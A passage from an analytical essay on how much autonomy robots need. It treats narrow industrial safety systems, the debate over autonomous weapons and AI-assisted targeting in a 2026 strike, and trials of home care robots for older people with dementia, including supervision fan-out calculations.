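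The usual safety measures also make rules easier to write, because they reduce the number of situations the rules must cover. A fence keeps out children, dogs and lost drivers. An interlock physically prevents a dangerous combination, such as a lift moving with its doors open. Once lifts had automatic doors and interlocks, they no longer needed an attendant. Checklists and training make operators act alike, and operators can use stated operating limits to judge when to stop relying on the machine. In terms of Ashby's law, these measures remove disturbances, so the machine needs fewer responses.

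But a dangerous task can be kept narrow only if somebody controls the site. A plant's owner can put up a fence and dismiss an operator who ignores the checklist. Nobody has that power over a city street, and on a battlefield the enemy tries to create situations the other side has not planned for.

### A valve and a defibrillator

Before a plant opens, engineers usually go through the design pipe by pipe, asking what would happen if the flow stopped, reversed or doubled. This gives them a long list of possible causes of high pressure. They look for one measurement that would reveal any of them, and they plan one action that is safe whatever the cause, such as closing a valve, instead of a separate response to each. They also check that the action won't just move the pressure upstream. They often fit three sensors and shut the plant down if any two read high, so one faulty sensor can neither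 cause a shutdown nor prevent one. People in the control room have the broader job of finding out why the pressure rose and deciding when to restart.

The automated external defibrillator, the box on the wall in stations and gyms, divides the work in a similar way. A bystander sticks two pads to the chest of someone who has collapsed. The machine checks the heart's electrical signal for two patterns that a shock may correct, ventricular fibrillation and fast ventricular tachycardia. If it finds neither, it won't deliver a shock, even if the bystander wants one. Manufacturers can test this decision against libraries of recorded heart rhythms because the input is a single kind of signal. The bystander has to notice that a man slumped on a bench isn't asleep, drag him out of a puddle, press on his chest, and stop his wife from holding his hand during the shock.

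A sceptic could object that these cases compare part of one job with the whole of another. Closing a valve is one part of running a plant, just as unlocking a pill dispenser is one part of looking after the mother, and both tasks are equally narrow. Looking after the mother should be compared with running the whole plant, and nobody can list everything that running a plant involves.

The complaint is right about P2, which is true mainly of the parts of dangerous jobs that people have handed to machines. It weakens C1 less, because plants have people on shift to do everything the valve can't. In the flat, if P4 holds, the machine has to do the rest as well.

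### Bounded morality

In *Counterpoint*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2015) applied similar reasoning to war, arguing that soldiers kill civilians at an unacceptable rate and that robots might eventually do better. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. Arkin considers this one of the reasons the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

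In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin argues that robots could outperform soldiers morally without reproducing the whole of human morality. He limits the claim to missions where "bounded morality" applies, meaning that a system keeps to moral standards within the situations it was designed for. His examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He would use such robots only in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency, and only alongside soldiers, with a way for people to override them. He expects robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until they do.

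The three missions are not equally bounded. A demilitarised zone resembles the fenced plant, because soldiers have already cleared nearly everyone out of it. A room, by contrast, may contain a family or a fighter trying to surrender, and Arkin himself lists recognising people who are out of the fight as an unsolved problem.

A cruder version of the argument appeared in the press in 2009, that a war robot is in many ways easier to create than other kinds of AI because the laws of war are over 150 years old and numerous treaties state them clearly. The philosopher Russell Blackford quoted this remark from an MSNBC story about Arkin's research in his blog post *Robot warriors to get a guide to ethics* (2009). In the passage he quotes, the remark is the reporter's own, not a quotation from Arkin. The story seems to have come from the Discovery Channel, since a Georgia Tech news listing dated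 18 May, *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works* (2009), has nearly the same opening sentences and credits them to Discovery.

The remark is also a poor argument, because a written law can still be a standard in Kaplow's sense. The ban on poisoned weapons is close to a rule, but the requirement that civilian losses not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage is a standard, and somebody has to work out what counts as excessive in each attack.

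### Civilians, proportionality and blame

In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), the British roboticist Noel Sharkey criticised Arkin's project on these grounds. He describes it as a plan to turn the laws of war and the rules of engagement into a large set of if-then conditions. The instruction "If civilian, do not shoot" would work if somebody could tell the robot exactly what a civilian is, but the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as, in essence, anyone who isn't a combatant. Sharkey gives hard cases, such as children whom fighters have forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. An enemy could also put weapons on the roof of a school to trick the robot into attacking it.

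Judging proportionality is harder still. Sharkey points out that there is no unit for comparing the value of killing an insurgent with the lives of the children nearby. Commanders make such judgements almost daily in war, but they do so subjectively and can be held accountable for them afterwards.

Sharkey wrote in 2012 that a robot's sensors might show that something was a human or an animal, but not much else. General-purpose models now recognise far more, and they learn from examples without a written definition. The lack of a definition is therefore no longer a good reason to think that a machine can't tell civilians from fighters, but it still supports calling the task open-ended, which is enough for the test of P2.

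Arkin's best defence is that the law supplies a default. The same protocol requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and a robot that doesn't need to protect itself can follow this rule strictly. If holding fire were always acceptable, the robot wouldn't need a separate response for every strange situation. However, it would have to recognise when it was in doubt, and the soldiers beside it might die while it waited. An army might have little use for a robot that held its fire whenever a scene was unusual, even if the robot was very safe for civilians.

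Sharkey allows that if every enemy fighter wore a clearly marked uniform, the problems might not differ much from those of conventional bombing. So he and Arkin partly disagree about how often missions in war are narrow. Blackford raised a similar doubt in 2009. He noted that Arkin's software was meant for places that civilians had left, and that this century's wars were unlikely to be fought in such places.

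The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection in *Killer Robots* (2007), before either of Arkin's essays appeared. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that nobody could fairly be blamed, whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine, and that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can be responsible for its killings. His objection applies to machines that choose for reasons of their own and whose actions people can't predict, not to existing fire-and-forget missiles. If a mission is narrow, the robot's designers and commanders can predict what it will do, so they can still be held responsible, like the engineers who set the valve's limit. Bounded morality would therefore answer much of Sparrow's objection, but only for missions as narrow as Arkin hopes.

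### Streets, emergencies and rubble

City driving is the clearest counterexample to the idea that dangerous tasks are generally narrow. Like the laws of war, traffic law is written down, but drivers constantly meet situations it doesn't settle, such as a police officer waving them through a red light or a ball rolling out from between parked cars. Driverless taxis nevertheless carry passengers through several American cities. Their operators have narrowed the job somewhat by keeping to areas they have mapped and employing remote staff who can guide the car when it needs help, but the taxis still drive on streets open to other traffic and pedestrians.

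A driverless car does have a default, which is to stop or pull over. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, but the engineers had not allowed for one in which the person was still under the car.

Emergency medicine is also dangerous and open-ended, but hospitals and ambulance services deal with this mostly by hiring people. Protocols and checklists cover the common emergencies, and a paramedic or doctor is there to notice when a patient doesn't fit them. Danger can reduce the autonomy a machine needs even when nobody can narrow the job, because people are more willing to pay for a qualified person when the work is dangerous. C1 could therefore be true even if P2 is false, since few people will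 pay for a nurse to spend every afternoon in the mother's flat.

In bomb disposal and disaster rescue, a qualified person often controls the robot by radio or cable. Sharkey cites estimates that American forces had between 6,000 and 12,000 ground robots in the Middle East, up from 150 in 2004, mostly for dealing with roadside bombs and looking into caves and buildings. Like the home humanoid, these robots don't need much autonomy because they are teleoperated. But Sharkey notes that they need many support staff and that one soldier can't steer several at once, which is part of why armies want more autonomy. The link can also fail. In 2011, a robot was stranded inside a reactor building at Fukushima after its communication cable failed. A robot that has to keep searching under rubble without a link must decide for itself where it is safe to dig.

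### When people are too slow

Some dangerous systems operate without human approval because a person could not decide in time. A car's airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second. The Phalanx gun on warships, which Arkin cites as an existing autonomous weapon, can find, track and shoot at a target by itself. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each shot would often be too late.

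P4 doesn't explain these cases, since there may be plenty of qualified people on the ship. Speed forces them to decide in advance, by listing the conditions under which the gun may fire. Speed therefore requires a great deal of independence but favours narrow tasks.

A list of narrow tasks can be wrong. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Shooting at anything that flies like a missile is a much less narrow task when the sky is full of friendly aircraft than when it is empty.

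Competition may also lead people to let machines make fast decisions whose scope nobody has narrowed. Sparrow predicted that the pressures leading armies to buy autonomous weapons would also lead them to let the weapons choose their targets, because a human operator slows the system down. Sharkey found a similar expectation in a 2009 US Air Force plan, under which people would move from being "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring decisions that the aircraft had made. Danger gives a plant's owner a reason to slow down or stop, whereas stopping may be the most dangerous thing to do in a battle.

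### Maven and the school at Minab

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 combined an open-ended task with very high stakes and great speed. The US military chose targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture. It identifies and ranks targets, proposes a unit and a weapon for each, and can produce a new list minutes after processing the damage reports. Officers then approve strikes on a screen. This is about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer's recommendation goes ahead only if a person agrees.

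The pace of the strikes makes it hard to know how much that agreement means. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers worked in parallel, and they had picked some targets long before, so 86 seconds isn't how long anyone spent on each decision. But if officers approve whatever appears on the screen, the software has more autonomy than anyone permitted. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems mostly worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

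On 28 February, the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including 168 in OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The legal journal Just Security and most later accounts trace the strike to military records that still listed the site as a target.

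Maven's role in the strike is disputed. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the site had probably come from a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed changes visible in satellite images. His sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. A later Bloomberg investigation, relayed by EconoTimes, gives the software a larger role. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the school, among other sites, for attack that day, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike.

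Accounts also differ about warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that officials ignored alerts about old intelligence in the Pentagon's target-development platform for "expediency". But 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. The two accounts may concern different software. Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon has not published its findings, although members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

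Whichever account is right, the US military had already tried to narrow the task. It had a target list, lawyers to review it and another check in the last day or two before a strike. These steps made it easy to check whether the site was on the list, but deciding whether it belonged there was still an open-ended task. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. According to 凤凰网, analysts noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

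The record so far gives little support to Arkin's hope of fewer civilian deaths. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed the early use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. But this is a weak test of Arkin's proposal, because Somalia is the kind of counterinsurgency he excluded.

### How much of the pattern is selection

Real systems occupy all four combinations of narrowness and stakes.

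| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Robot vacuum: cleans the floor and avoids obstacles | Shutdown valve: closes when the pressure passes a limit |
| **Open-ended** | The Stanford and Caltech kitchen robot: finds, fetches and throws out things on request | Driverless taxi: carries passengers through city traffic |

The kitchen robot belongs on the left when it gathers coffee bags and on the right when somebody asks it for medicine. The driverless taxi shows that dangerous tasks are not always narrow. Still, most of the dangerous machines that people trust to act alone are much more like the valve than the taxi.

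Some dangerous tasks are narrow partly because the danger led people to narrow them. The best evidence comes from following one job over time. Lifts, for example, needed an attendant until engineers had made the dangerous mistakes impossible. Wherever someone controls the site, regulators, insurers and the fear of lawsuits all push them to narrow the task.

The rest is a selection effect. Suppose there are 100 dangerous jobs, of which 30 are narrow and 70 open-ended, and that people have automated 24 of the narrow ones and 7 of the others. Then 77% of the automated jobs are narrow, compared with 30% of all dangerous jobs. Anyone who looked only at the automated jobs would conclude that dangerous work is mostly narrow. Accidents strengthen this effect by removing open-ended systems from service. Albergotti notes that one accident led Uber to shut down its self-driving programme, and that another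 ended Cruise's taxi service in San Francisco.

Selection probably explains more of the pattern than regulation does, since firefighting, rescue and emergency medicine have had strict rules for decades without becoming narrow. Selection also weakens the contrast between the valve and the care robot, because it means comparing a machine that people already trust to work alone with one proposed for a job that people still do. Most machines now used in homes are narrow too, and many dangerous jobs that people still do are as open-ended as an afternoon caring for the mother. The settings still differ in who handles whatever the machine can't. A plant has a control room, an ambulance has a crew, and even a driverless taxi has remote staff who can guide it.

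## Care for older people when nobody is free to supervise

P4 is the premise that homes seldom have a qualified person free to make the decisions a machine can't. If P4 is false, the care robot needs no more autonomy than the teleoperated humanoid, however varied the situations it faces. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn starts from a similar premise and draws a stronger conclusion, that care robots must be able to make moral decisions.

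### From living at home to moral decisions

Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, argues that a robot that helped with medicine, meals and getting out of bed might let an older person stay at home instead of moving into a care home, and so keep more control over her own life. The robot can do this only if it doesn't need constant supervision by human carers. A robot working alone in somebody's home will face conflicts of value, for example over how soon to disturb a woman who hasn't moved for a while, so it needs some capacity to make moral decisions. Misselhorn means only that the robot would choose between options by moral criteria, much as a chess program chooses between moves, without being conscious or responsible for what it does.

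It is easy to read too much into the step about supervision, because a robot can do without permanent supervision and still need a good deal of it. A carer who visits at eight, one and six isn't supervising permanently, and many people already live at home with this kind of care.

The step from conflicts of value to moral decisions is weaker, because people can often settle a conflict in advance. One of Misselhorn's own examples is EthEl, a medicine reminder that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson designed and ran on a small humanoid robot. A doctor or nurse enters the worst harm that could follow from a missed dose and when it would begin. The program scores harm, benefit and respect for the patient's wishes, and uses the scores to work out when to remind her again and when to tell someone. A later version notifies staff if she would come to any harm or lose a large benefit, and otherwise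 accepts her refusal. People made most of the moral judgements in the scoring beforehand, as engineers did for the valve.

Misselhorn objects that such a rule is rigid, covers only reminders, and replaces the patient's values with those of experts. These are good objections to using EthEl as a general carer. But she also describes "implicit moral agents", machines with values such as security built in, and a simple care robot could be one of these. For example, it could be built never to block the front door and always to phone someone after a second missed dose. Her conclusion holds only if the robot's job is too broad for anyone to settle the conflicts beforehand, so it depends on P1 as well as P4.

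Misselhorn's own proposal is a "moral avatar". The user works through scenarios, the robot infers how she ranks values such as health and privacy, and it acts on that ranking in new cases. She can correct or overrule the robot at any time. Misselhorn intends the avatar for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired, so it excludes the mother.

This is awkward for P4. A frail woman with a clear mind is herself a qualified person, and she is at home all afternoon, so a robot that isn't sure whether to close the curtains can ask her. It would have to decide alone mainly when she was asleep, ill or about to forget something. The mother needs a robot that can decide for itself far more often, but she is less able to train it or notice its mistakes.

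### Who is in the house

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two settings. A care home usually has staff on site, regular rounds and a procedure for calling more help. A private home depends on relatives, visiting carers and community services, often with long gaps between visits and very little technical support.

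Gaps in supervision are long even where relatives do a lot. According to Downs, in *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, 15 million unpaid carers in America provide 18 billion hours of care a year, or about 23 hours each out of the 168 in a week. Paying for the rest is expensive. Help at home costs an average of nearly $6,000 a month, according to *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025).

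So P4 is true of most hours in many homes, but that depends on money and staffing. Misselhorn herself questions whether a shortage of carers has to be met with automation, and suggests letting more people migrate to do the work. In some homes a relative is present all day but is ill, exhausted or looking after a child.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Since supervision comes in degrees, it helps to work out how much of it a robot uses. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple measure in 2003. Neglect tolerance ($NT$) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user stops paying attention. Interaction effort ($IE$) is, roughly, the time the user spends each time the robot needs her. The robot takes up a share $IE/(IE+NT)$ of her time, and the number of robots she could look after, which they call fan-out, is one divided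 by that share:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IE}{IE} = \frac{NT}{IE} + 1.$$

If a robot runs for 20 minutes between requests that each take four minutes of its supervisor's time, its fan-out, the number of such robots one person can supervise, is 20/4 + 1 = 6. If it runs for only two minutes, the fan-out is 2/4 + 1 = 1.5. In practice that means one robot, which leaves the supervisor free for two minutes in every six.

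Over a four-hour afternoon, the first robot would call the daughter ten times and take 40 minutes of her time. The second would call 40 times and take two hours and 40 minutes. She might be able to keep her job with the first robot, but probably not with the second.

The formula also gives the independence a job requires. If a supervisor can spare a share $a$ of her time, the robot has to run unaided for at least

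$$NT = IE\left(\frac{1}{a} - 1\right).$$

If a daughter can spare 5% of her afternoon to supervise her mother's care robot, and each call takes four minutes, the robot must run on its own for 76 minutes between calls. With a full-time supervisor watching six robots, each robot needs to run for only 20 minutes between calls of the same length. A robot caring for the same mother in the same flat can therefore need very different amounts of autonomy, depending on how much time its supervisor has for it.

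Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* later used a variant that divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time. If the robots stand still while somebody instructs them, this gives 5 and 0.5 for the same two cases, because it leaves out the robot that is getting attention. The two versions agree for a machine that keeps moving while someone steers it, such as a car. Olsen and Wood also found that measuring neglect time in advance gave figures that were much too high. Their users stepped in before the simulated robots got stuck, and set them short goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. The daughter would probably also check the camera between calls.

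Fan-out is an average, and requests don't arrive evenly. Suppose one operator has six of the 20-minute robots, and the gaps between requests and the time each request takes both vary at random (exponentially, as in the standard queueing model). The operator will be busy when about seven in ten requests arrive, and the average wait will be nearly six minutes. With three robots, the average wait falls to about a minute and a half. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators helping automated vehicles past road works, also found that the average wait grew with the number of requests.

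Laboratory robots can already need much less help than these. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured robots learning to handle small objects, and estimated from single-robot runs that ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper adds that these averages don't limit how long a robot might wait or how many might call at once. A robot holding a test tube can pause until someone answers, but if the mother is putting on her coat to catch a bus, an answer that takes six minutes comes too late.

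A stranger also takes longer to help than the daughter. Olsen and Wood count the time an operator takes to understand each robot's situation as part of the interaction. If an operator needs two extra minutes to work out whose flat this is and why there are photographs on the carpet, each request takes six minutes and the fan-out drops from 6 to 4.3.

### Reminders in New Hampshire

Some robots already look after people with dementia for hours at a time with no one supervising. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes one in the flat of Brenda and Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him and could not find enough paid help. A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire runs their robot, a Stretch 4 they call Robbie. It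 has a wheeled base, a pole and a telescoping gripper, and its maker, Hello Robot, sells it for nearly $30,000.

Several times a day, Robbie rolls into the living room and asks Brian a yes-or-no question, such as whether he wants to exercise now. If he says yes, Robbie plays an exercise video on its screen. It also reminds him to eat lunch, drink water and take his medicine. The complete care protocol is on the couple's wall. Some items depend on what Brian does. For example, the prompts about washing start only after he goes into the bathroom.

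Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave Brian for long. Now she goes to the shop, or to play mahjong, and "Robbie's gonna take care of him". This is a success by the standard of P4, since the robot gives her the free afternoon that the daughter wants. The robot needs very little breadth to do this, because people chose the prompts and their triggers, and it has to work out where Brian is, whether a trigger has occurred, and how to reach him.

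The laboratory's other homes follow the same pattern. Sanborn reports a pilot planned to run for about six months with each of five families. In one home, the robot suggested that the husband take a walk with his wife when the temperature passed 65°F. Another family needed an alarm because the husband, who was recovering from a broken hip, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. Downs describes a protocol for a man who has trouble with the microwave. If motion sensors detect him standing in front of it for longer than a set time, the robot drives over and shows him a video of how to use it.

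With that last rule, the robot doesn't have to recognise the many forms confusion can take, because standing still at a microwave is a good enough sign of it. If the robot is mistaken, the result is an unwanted video.

In 2026 Downs reported on two of the couples, each of whom had lived with the robot for at least three months. The carers felt less burdened, though the results are preliminary and the sample is very small. The robot supplemented a human carer but did not function at the level of one. The team could not offer technical support around the clock.

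The team had reason to worry about support, because family carers in Arthanat, Begum and colleagues (2020) had said that complexity, breakdowns and extra work would stop them using such a robot. The computer scientist Momotaz Begum, who leads the technical work, told Sanborn in 2025 that the robot was still a prototype maintained by graduate students. By September 2026, *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (University of New Hampshire, 2026) described it as needing no daily maintenance. These accounts can both be true if families rarely have to maintain the robot themselves and the students fix what goes wrong.

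### What stopped the therapy sessions

*Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) gives a better record of what went wrong. The researchers left a small robot and a tablet for a week in the homes of nine people with dementia in Britain. The robot delivered cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of conversation and puzzles meant to exercise memory and language. The researchers wrote all its lines in advance. The robot showed pictures, asked about them, checked the answers by matching text, and replied with encouragement.

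Participants were asked to complete one session a day. They completed 31 sessions, some on the same day, and missed 37 days.

| Why the session didn't happen | Missed sessions |
|---|---|
| No carer available | 10 |
| Technical failure, such as lost power or internet | 8 |
| Loss of interest | 7 |
| Trouble with the tablet | 6 |
| Other things to do | 6 |

The largest cause was P4 itself. The robot could run a whole session alone, but several participants couldn't start one alone. Esther, who was 81, couldn't swipe to unlock the tablet. Henry, who was 98 and lived alone, completed no sessions because his children visited only occasionally. Participants who lived with family averaged 4.3 sessions, compared with 2.8 for those who lived alone. A carer was present for about half of all sessions.

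These homes needed someone to unlock a screen, reconnect the internet or notice that Gideon had unplugged the system, rather than someone to supply moral judgement. Akinrintoyo and Salomons could fix the swipe in an afternoon, but other such obstacles will turn up in the next nine homes. A visiting relative deals with them without thinking of them as a task.

Even so, the robot did quite well compared with therapy given by people. In an earlier large trial, in which relatives or professionals gave the therapy, only 40% of pairs managed at least two sessions a week. Six of the nine participants managed this with the robot. But they used it for only a week, while it was new and after a researcher had set it up, which is easier than keeping the habit going for months.

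Older people were left alone with fairly independent robots well before anyone could make those robots do a wide range of tasks. About a decade earlier, *Log Data Analysis of Long-Term Household Trials*, by Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, reported on Hobbit, a one-armed robot on wheels that spent three weeks with each of 18 older people in Austria, Sweden and Greece. According to *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults*, it could pick things up from the floor, respond to emergencies, and offer games, exercises and calls. The users chose what it did and when. In 2018, two companion robots between them spent a week in each of 20 older people's flats in Erfurt, Germany, with nobody there to supervise.

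### Care homes in Japan

A robot that needs attention is a burden even in care homes, which have staff. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home, first watching staff work and then following the introduction of three robots. Hug lifted people, Paro was a furry seal that responded to touch, and Pepper was a humanoid that helped with recreation. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview about his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright calls the attempts to introduce them failures.

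Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes one writer's observation that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean and start the robots, explain them to residents again and again, watch them in use and put them away. A robot that saves a carer 20 minutes but takes 25 to fetch, explain and store uses more time than it saves, however well it works while it is running. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a similar problem in laboratories, where a robot may run by itself for a long time but only after its designers have spent far longer reprogramming it. Leaving this work out overstates fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once.

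Wright studied one home and three machines from the 2010s. A broader study by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, summarised in APARC's *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan's Aging Society*, found that nursing homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than homes without them. All of the difference was among non-regular employees. This could mean that robots make extra work, as Wright found, or that they make the job pleasant enough for homes to fill their vacancies. Homes that can afford more staff may also be the ones that buy robots.

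Lee favours the second explanation. Experience Life's *Can Robots Rescue Our Nursing Homes?* quotes Lee's finding that the link with staffing is strongest for monitoring robots, which alert staff when, for example, a resident is about to fall out of bed. The robot decides only whether to raise the alarm, and a carer down the corridor decides whether to help the resident back into bed, take him to the toilet or sit with him. In the mother's flat, the same robot would ring the daughter at her desk, half an hour away.

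### Hiring an operator

A company can also provide a remote operator when nobody at home is free to supervise. 1X, a Norwegian-American firm, is doing this with NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for private homes. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and explains that operators will control NEO at first because it can't yet work fully by itself. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian report from October, says the operator wears a virtual-reality headset. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, writes that NEO's hands are impressive but that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

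It is unclear whether NEO has reached any customers. In July, Mielnik expected it in American homes at the end of 2026. On 9 October, Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, still described it as available for pre-order, but Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, says it already ships to homes in the United States. Until someone confirms deliveries, NEO is evidence of what a company thinks it can sell, not of how well the arrangement works.

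The subscription price suggests that operators can't steer each robot for long. At $20 an hour, an operator who steered one for four hours on 22 weekday afternoons would cost $1,760 a month, more than three times the subscription. If each operator looked after six robots, the cost per home would fall to $293, but the mother would wait nearly six minutes for help. With three robots per operator, the wait would be tolerable for most things, but the cost would be $587, which exceeds the subscription even before the cost of the robot is included. An operator in a poorer country might cost $5 an hour and could then give one home full attention for $440 a month. That would be a version of Misselhorn's suggestion about migration in which the carers work from their own countries.

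Misselhorn considers teleoperation and rejects it because a teleoperated robot can't remind someone to take a medicine that she is about to forget. This is a good objection if the user steers the robot, though it matters less for users who need physical help more than reminders, such as a man with quadriplegia who has controlled a Stretch robot in his own home with a cursor and clicks. A hired operator could give reminders, but only by watching the older person or by relying on the robot to notice when something was wrong, which is a large part of the broad capability that the operator was supposed to make unnecessary.

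Watching the mother remotely has drawbacks too. To steer NEO, an operator needs the view from the robot's cameras, which in the flat would include the letter from the hospital and the mother in her nightdress. Blurring the picture or closing off the bedroom would protect her privacy, but would also hide some of what a carer ought to notice. The operator would also control a pair of arms near her tablets and purse. And the connection can fail, as it did in the Co-STAR trial, where Benjamin's robot kept dropping off the home Wi-Fi.

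Cleaning suits teleoperation much better than caring for the mother does, partly because a cleaning can be scheduled, while nobody can know in advance when she will need help. Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home cleaning service. Customers can lock away anything private and go out during the cleaning, and if the connection drops, the floor stays dirty for an hour. An operator could do the awkward parts and leave the rest to a model like Helix 2.5.

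### What the robots left to people

The deployments divide the decisions as follows.

| Deployment | Robot decides | People decide |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire robots | Whether a trigger has occurred; how to reach the person | Which triggers matter; what to say; everything outside the protocol |
| Co-STAR | Whether an answer matches; which prepared reply to give | When to start; what to talk about; how to fix faults |
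| Hobbit | How to move around and pick things up | Which function to use, and when |
| Monitoring robots in Japan | Whether to call someone | What to do about it |
| NEO, as sold | Some of the movements | Most of the chore, through an operator |

Care robots have so far succeeded mostly by avoiding broad autonomy. The most convincing case, the Marquis flat, combines a short list of prompts with a lot of independence. This counts against C1 if "useful" means worth having, because a household can get real help from a machine with hardly more functions than a mobile pill dispenser. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) reports that Qiyuan Robotics is taking the same approach, starting with an 88-centimetre companion because homes are too chaotic for a full-sized humanoid meant to do everything.

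But the home trials have a selection effect, as the dangerous jobs did. Laboratories put robots into homes to do what robots can already do, so the trials could hardly have shown that broad autonomy was necessary. They show that robots can give narrow help, and that this help doesn't cover everything. When Brenda goes out, nobody is there to deal with whatever the protocol omits. The arrangement is safe more because she has judged that Brian will be all right for the length of a shopping trip than because of what the robot can do.

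Begum's team may find out how large the remainder is. Begum told Sanborn that "Generalist AI is not ready yet" for robots that serve people directly, so her team writes protocols for each household. She hopes these will eventually form a database of services that meets most needs. If the fiftieth family needs almost nothing that the first 49 didn't, then a long list of services can cover most home care, and P1 is wrong about it. So far every new participant has brought new technical problems, but five families are too few to tell whether the list is levelling off.

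With a robot like Robbie, the daughter could cover much of her mother's afternoon. If her mother refused lunch, the robot could ask again in half an hour. If she opened the front door, a sensor could set off a recorded message and a phone call. The man who has come about the boiler is harder to handle. A camera might show that he isn't her son, but whether to let him in depends on whether anyone has booked a repair.

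## How much robot autonomy the people being helped want

The mother may want to decide for herself whether to let in the man who has come about the boiler, since it is her home. If she wants to make most of the afternoon's decisions and can, the job requires less autonomy than C1 suggests.

### Doing and choosing

A robot can make someone less dependent on other people without giving her more say over her own life. *Ethics at the Intersection of Intelligent Assistive Technology, Ageing, and the Home*, a review of the ethical literature, distinguishes independence from self-determination for this reason.

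In *Granny and the robots*, Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, the critic of Arkin's project, retell a woman's account of visiting her husband in hospital, where he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. When she complained, the nurse told her not to worry, because the staff would have changed the sheets. The Sharkeys suggest that a robot wheelchair could have come when he called and taken him to the toilet. The wheelchair would have to find its own way, so a more autonomous machine would give the man more control over his life. Most of the people interviewed for *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* also hoped for a robot that would let them do things when they liked, without waiting for an assistant.

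If a daughter programs a robot to cook her mother's lunch at half past twelve, the mother may lose the choice of what to eat, and may also lose the ability to cook. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) warns that relying too much on a robot could make people frailer, and suggests that the robot take more initiative on days when the user is unwell.

In terms of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, a robot usually supports a person's autonomy when it carries out their choices and displaces it when it chooses for them. The distinction is not always clear, because people also care about how a robot carries out a task.

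### Feeding by robot

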